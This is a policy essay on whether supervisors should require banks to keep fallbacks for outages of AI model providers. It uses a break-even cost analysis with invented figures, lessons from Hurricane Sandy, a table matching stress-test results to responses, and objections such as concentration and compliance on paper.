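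For payments, the FPC's system-wide tolerance gives a clear threshold for requiring fallbacks, but other services have no common limit. In 2024 the Bank of England listed insurance, lending and deposit-taking among the services vital to financial stability, and said that the FPC would consider setting tolerances beyond payments. Until it does, a supervisor has to use the limits that firms set for themselves. Because a cautious firm with a strict limit would report a breach where a careless firm would not, the supervisor should also compare the actual delays. In the EU, the European Systemic Risk Board has been piloting a similar system-wide threshold, above which the authorities may need to step in, according to Finadium's *ESRB proposes operational policy tools for pan-European cyber resilience*.

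To justify a mandatory fallback, a supervisor has to show from the test how delays at some firms would hurt others. The Bank's 2024 document treats each firm's own resilience as the foundation but accepts that it may not be enough, because firms can share suppliers and weaknesses. It also says that no operational incident up to then had materially affected UK financial stability, so a supervisor cannot take systemic harm for granted. If a bank loses only its tool for summarising meetings, the harm falls on that bank, which can decide for itself whether a fallback is worth buying.

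Hurricane Sandy showed why a fallback needs to work when everyone needs it. On Sunday 28 October 2012 the New York Stock Exchange announced that it would close its trading floor and move trading to its electronic exchange, under a plan that it had proposed in 2009 and never used. The exchange's chief operating officer had said that brokers would need to do almost nothing new, but two and a half hours after the announcement the exchange's biggest customers opposed the plan on a conference call. Switching would have meant sending programmers into the city that night, and some member firms had skipped the last test in March, according to Treasury & Risk's *Sandy shows Wall Street no less vulnerable* (2012).

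By about 11 pm the exchanges had decided to close, and the markets stayed shut for two days. Staff safety was part of the reason, but the firms that had to use the fallback also did not trust it, though its owner thought it was ready. The 2003 paper would not have helped, because it covered settlement and left out trading. After the storm, regulators including FINRA, which oversees brokers, jointly reviewed firms' continuity plans.

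An AI fallback could fail all firms in the same way, and the failure might be worse because the shortage would appear only after firms had switched. A rule should therefore not require a fallback that has worked only for one firm at a time.

Mandatory fallbacks would be justified only if no lighter measure would work. The Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 requires British regulators to keep burdens in proportion to benefits, and they must publish a cost-benefit analysis with most proposed rules. Trying lighter measures first goes beyond these requirements. Lagging banks spent much more when the ECB followed up closely on its 2024 test, which suggests that firms often fix their own weaknesses when a supervisor follows up.

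Close supervision works less well on a shortage that no firm can fix alone. A bank can train more staff or approve a second model, but it cannot make that model's provider add computing capacity or serve payments before advertising. The fourth condition is therefore easier to meet for duties on providers than for most duties on firms.

### Whether the mandate is worth its cost

Suppose, using invented figures, that a test shows losing one provider for three weeks would cause £2 billion of harm (L0) to people outside the affected firms, through late payments, unpaid claims and similar problems. The required fallback would reduce the harm to £0.5 billion (L1). It would cost firms £60 million a year (C), which could be £30 million of annual upkeep plus £150 million of set-up costs spread over five years. The chance of such a loss in a given year is p.

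The mandate is worth its cost if p × (L0 − L1) is greater than C. Here the fallback saves £1.5 billion each time the provider is lost, so the break-even p is £60 million ÷ £1.5 billion, or 4% a year, which is one such event every 25 years on average.

| Yearly chance of the loss | Average harm avoided per year | Net benefit after the £60 million cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | £15 million | −£45 million |
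| 4% | £60 million | £0 |
| 10% | £150 million | £90 million |
| 25% | £375 million | £315 million |

A stress test can produce rough values for L0 and L1, and firms can estimate C. The test cannot produce p, and there is little history to estimate it from. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, so banks have been able to buy models of roughly this kind for nearly four years. In that time one leading model disappeared worldwide for more than a week, which suggests a p of about 25% for the loss of a single model. No leading provider has lost all its models worldwide for a week, so the £2 billion event has not yet happened.

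A count of zero over four years is weak evidence about p. The chance of four quiet years would be 85% if p were 4%, and 96% if p were 1%. The record is therefore almost as likely if the mandate breaks even as if it wastes three quarters of its cost. Even if p were 50%, four quiet years would occur about one time in 16.

The next loss may also depend on someone's decision, and past frequencies predict decisions badly. The day after the order, Crosman (2026) reported in *Anthropic shuts down Mythos 5, Fable 5 due to government order* that officials said they were responding to a jailbreaking risk that Anthropic considered minimal. Another administration, or the same one after a worse incident, might judge differently. The value of p also varies by country, as the June order and the Hong Kong restrictions showed.

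A supervisor is more honest publishing the break-even probability than inventing an estimate of the actual one. A mandate that breaks even at 0.5% is much easier to defend than one that needs 30%. Supervisors may reasonably accept a mandate that falls slightly short of breaking even, because a £2 billion shock concentrated in one month could spread in ways that an average does not capture. The 2003 paper discussed costs and benefits without estimating the chance of another wide-scale disruption.

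The same arithmetic shows why the third condition matters. If every firm turns to the same second provider and it can serve only a few of them, the harm might fall only from £2 billion to £1.8 billion. The cost is still £60 million, but the break-even p rises from 4% to 30%.

It also shows how to compare a heavy measure with a light one. Suppose a rule requiring providers to serve urgent work first would cost £10 million a year and cut the harm to £0.8 billion. The rule would break even at a p of about 0.8%. The full fallback would cost £50 million a year more and save only another £0.3 billion, so the extra spending would break even at a p of nearly 17%. A regulator that compared the full fallback only with doing nothing would miss this.

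Some firms will buy fallbacks voluntarily. Foreign banks have been looking for more providers since June, and PYMNTS's *Trump AI Restrictions Spur Shift Toward Open-Source Models* (2026) reported growing interest in open-source models for the same reason. If half of the firms do so and they account for half of the avoidable harm, the break-even for the rest stays at 4%. But the largest firms may act first. If that half accounts for 80% of the avoidable harm, the mandate would cost the others £30 million a year to save £0.3 billion, and the break-even rises to 10%.

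### Matching results to responses

| Test result | Response it supports |
|---|---|
| Many firms cannot say which services used the lost model | Disclosure, then another test |
| One firm breaches its tolerance and the others cope | Supervision of that firm, and no mandate |
| Staff handle the work within tolerance | No mandate, and a repeat test if teams shrink or volumes grow |
| Firms breach only when the model never returns | Tested exit plans |
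| Many firms breach because they have no approved substitute, although other providers have room | A second provider approved in advance |
| Substitutes run short under shared load, but all the urgent work would fit | A duty on providers to serve vital services first |
| Substitutes run short, and even the urgent work does not fit | Reserved capacity, self-hosted models or simpler software for vital services, and no second-provider mandate |
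| Services keep running, but nearly every firm ends up on one provider | A different kind of fallback for some firms, or a concentration limit |
| Firms pass on paper and few have tested live | No decision until live tests confirm the answers |

The shared-load results are evidence against requiring a second provider, which is probably the first rule most people would think of. In the invented sector of 45 firms, only about eight could move at once, so the rule would make each firm look prepared without making the sector much safer. A duty to serve urgent work first would improve safety more and cost much less.

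The test result for staff can change quickly. A fraud team that copes in 2027 may be half the size in 2029, and the remaining staff may be out of practice. A minimum staffing rule would prevent that, but it would cost more than repeating the test and would stop a bank from saving money where it had found a better fallback.

A breach at one firm could still do wide damage if the firm is a very large bank or processes payments for others. But the supervisor can order that firm to fix the problem without writing a rule for the other 44.

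Results will often be mixed, and they will come with ranges. If the number of breaches depends mainly on spare capacity that providers have not disclosed, the supervisor knows what to ask them but does not yet have grounds for mandating fallbacks.

### Objections to mandates

Fixed costs are hardest on small firms. Contracts, tests and approvals for a second model might cost a small building society nearly as much as they cost a large bank. The American agencies addressed this with their 5% threshold. In 2006 they decided against extending the practices to more firms, citing the burden, according to Institutional Investor's *Agencies don't recommend expanding scope of sound practices*. A rule on AI could also use a threshold, but it should take into account the services that depend on a firm as well as the firm's size. A small company that handles claims for six insurers may matter more than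 a medium-sized bank. Some firms will be tempted to stay just below any threshold.

Large firms lack specialists more than they lack money. In its letter *Frontier AI* (2026), AFME, a trade body for banks in Europe's wholesale markets, asked the ECB to postpone inspections and penetration tests and to cancel an IT questionnaire, arguing that this work takes specialists away from urgent security repairs. AFME speaks for its members and was writing about cyberattacks, but some of the same specialists would have to build and test AI fallbacks. A mandate introduced during a wave of security patching could leave banks less safe for a while, which is a good reason to phase it in, as the American agencies did when they generally allowed large firms three years.

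Weaker models make worse decisions, and a mandate could force banks to use them. Suppose the hypothetical bank's main model lets through 20 fraudulent payments a day and its fallback lets through 50. Over 19 days the fallback would let through 570 more frauds than the main model, costing £1.14 million at £2,000 each. Without a fallback, 152,000 payments would be waiting by then. The weaker model looks clearly better for held payments, but the bank would do better to let the queue grow for decisions that can wait, such as requests for a higher credit limit. A rule should cover only services where delay does more harm than the extra mistakes, and L1 in the cost test has to include those mistakes.

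A mandate could also create the concentration it was meant to reduce. If regulators tell every firm to choose a substitute, many will choose the same one because it is the best available. In 2003 commenters made a similar complaint about back-up sites, which clustered in a few places and often belonged to the same outside suppliers. The agencies responded by advising firms that used such suppliers to consider the risk of not getting access in a crisis. This advice was weak because no firm could see how many others had booked the same space.

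If 30 banks run copies of the same open-weight model on their own computers, they may share its mistakes, but one bank's demand does not slow another's model. For a rule about payments, shared mistakes are probably less dangerous than slowdowns from shared demand.

The best-supported objection to mandatory fallbacks is that firms might comply only on paper. The GAO's auditors found that one of the seven critical organisations had never tried to run a business day from its back-up site, and another had not fully tested whether its fallback could handle its full volume. Yet both counted as successes of a programme that told firms to test. Finextra's *US financial sector passes resiliency test* reports that two others had run live business days from sites other than their main ones, and that some organisations covered by the 2003 paper regularly shared or moved work between sites. A rule could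 therefore require firms to use their fallbacks instead of only having them ready. For example, the fallback might have to carry the whole service for one ordinary working day every six months, with the firm reporting the queue and the errors. Firms could still choose a quiet day, so the supervisor should sometimes pick the date.

Extra requirements may deter firms from adopting useful AI. Suppose the mandate led some banks to give up a tool that prevented £40 million of fraud a year. The mandate's annual cost would then rise from £60 million to £100 million, and the break-even p from 4% to about 6.7%. A regulator should include such losses if it can estimate them. But some deterrence is reasonable. If a bank can afford to run payment checks on a model only by having no fallback, its customers bear a risk that the price doesn't reflect.

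The last objection is that present rules, such as DORA's on exit strategies, are enough. Supervisors are using their existing powers. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reported in October that the Bank of England and the ECB were pressing banks to improve their recovery plans. If a test finds that a firm never rehearsed its exit, the firm has broken an existing rule, and a second rule requiring the same thing would add little.

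This objection is right about most failures at single firms, but it does not cover cases where every firm follows the rules and the sector still fails. If all the firms have rehearsed exits to the same backup provider on different days, most of those exits could fail when all the firms need them at once. Stricter enforcement of the exit rules would not help, because no firm has broken them.
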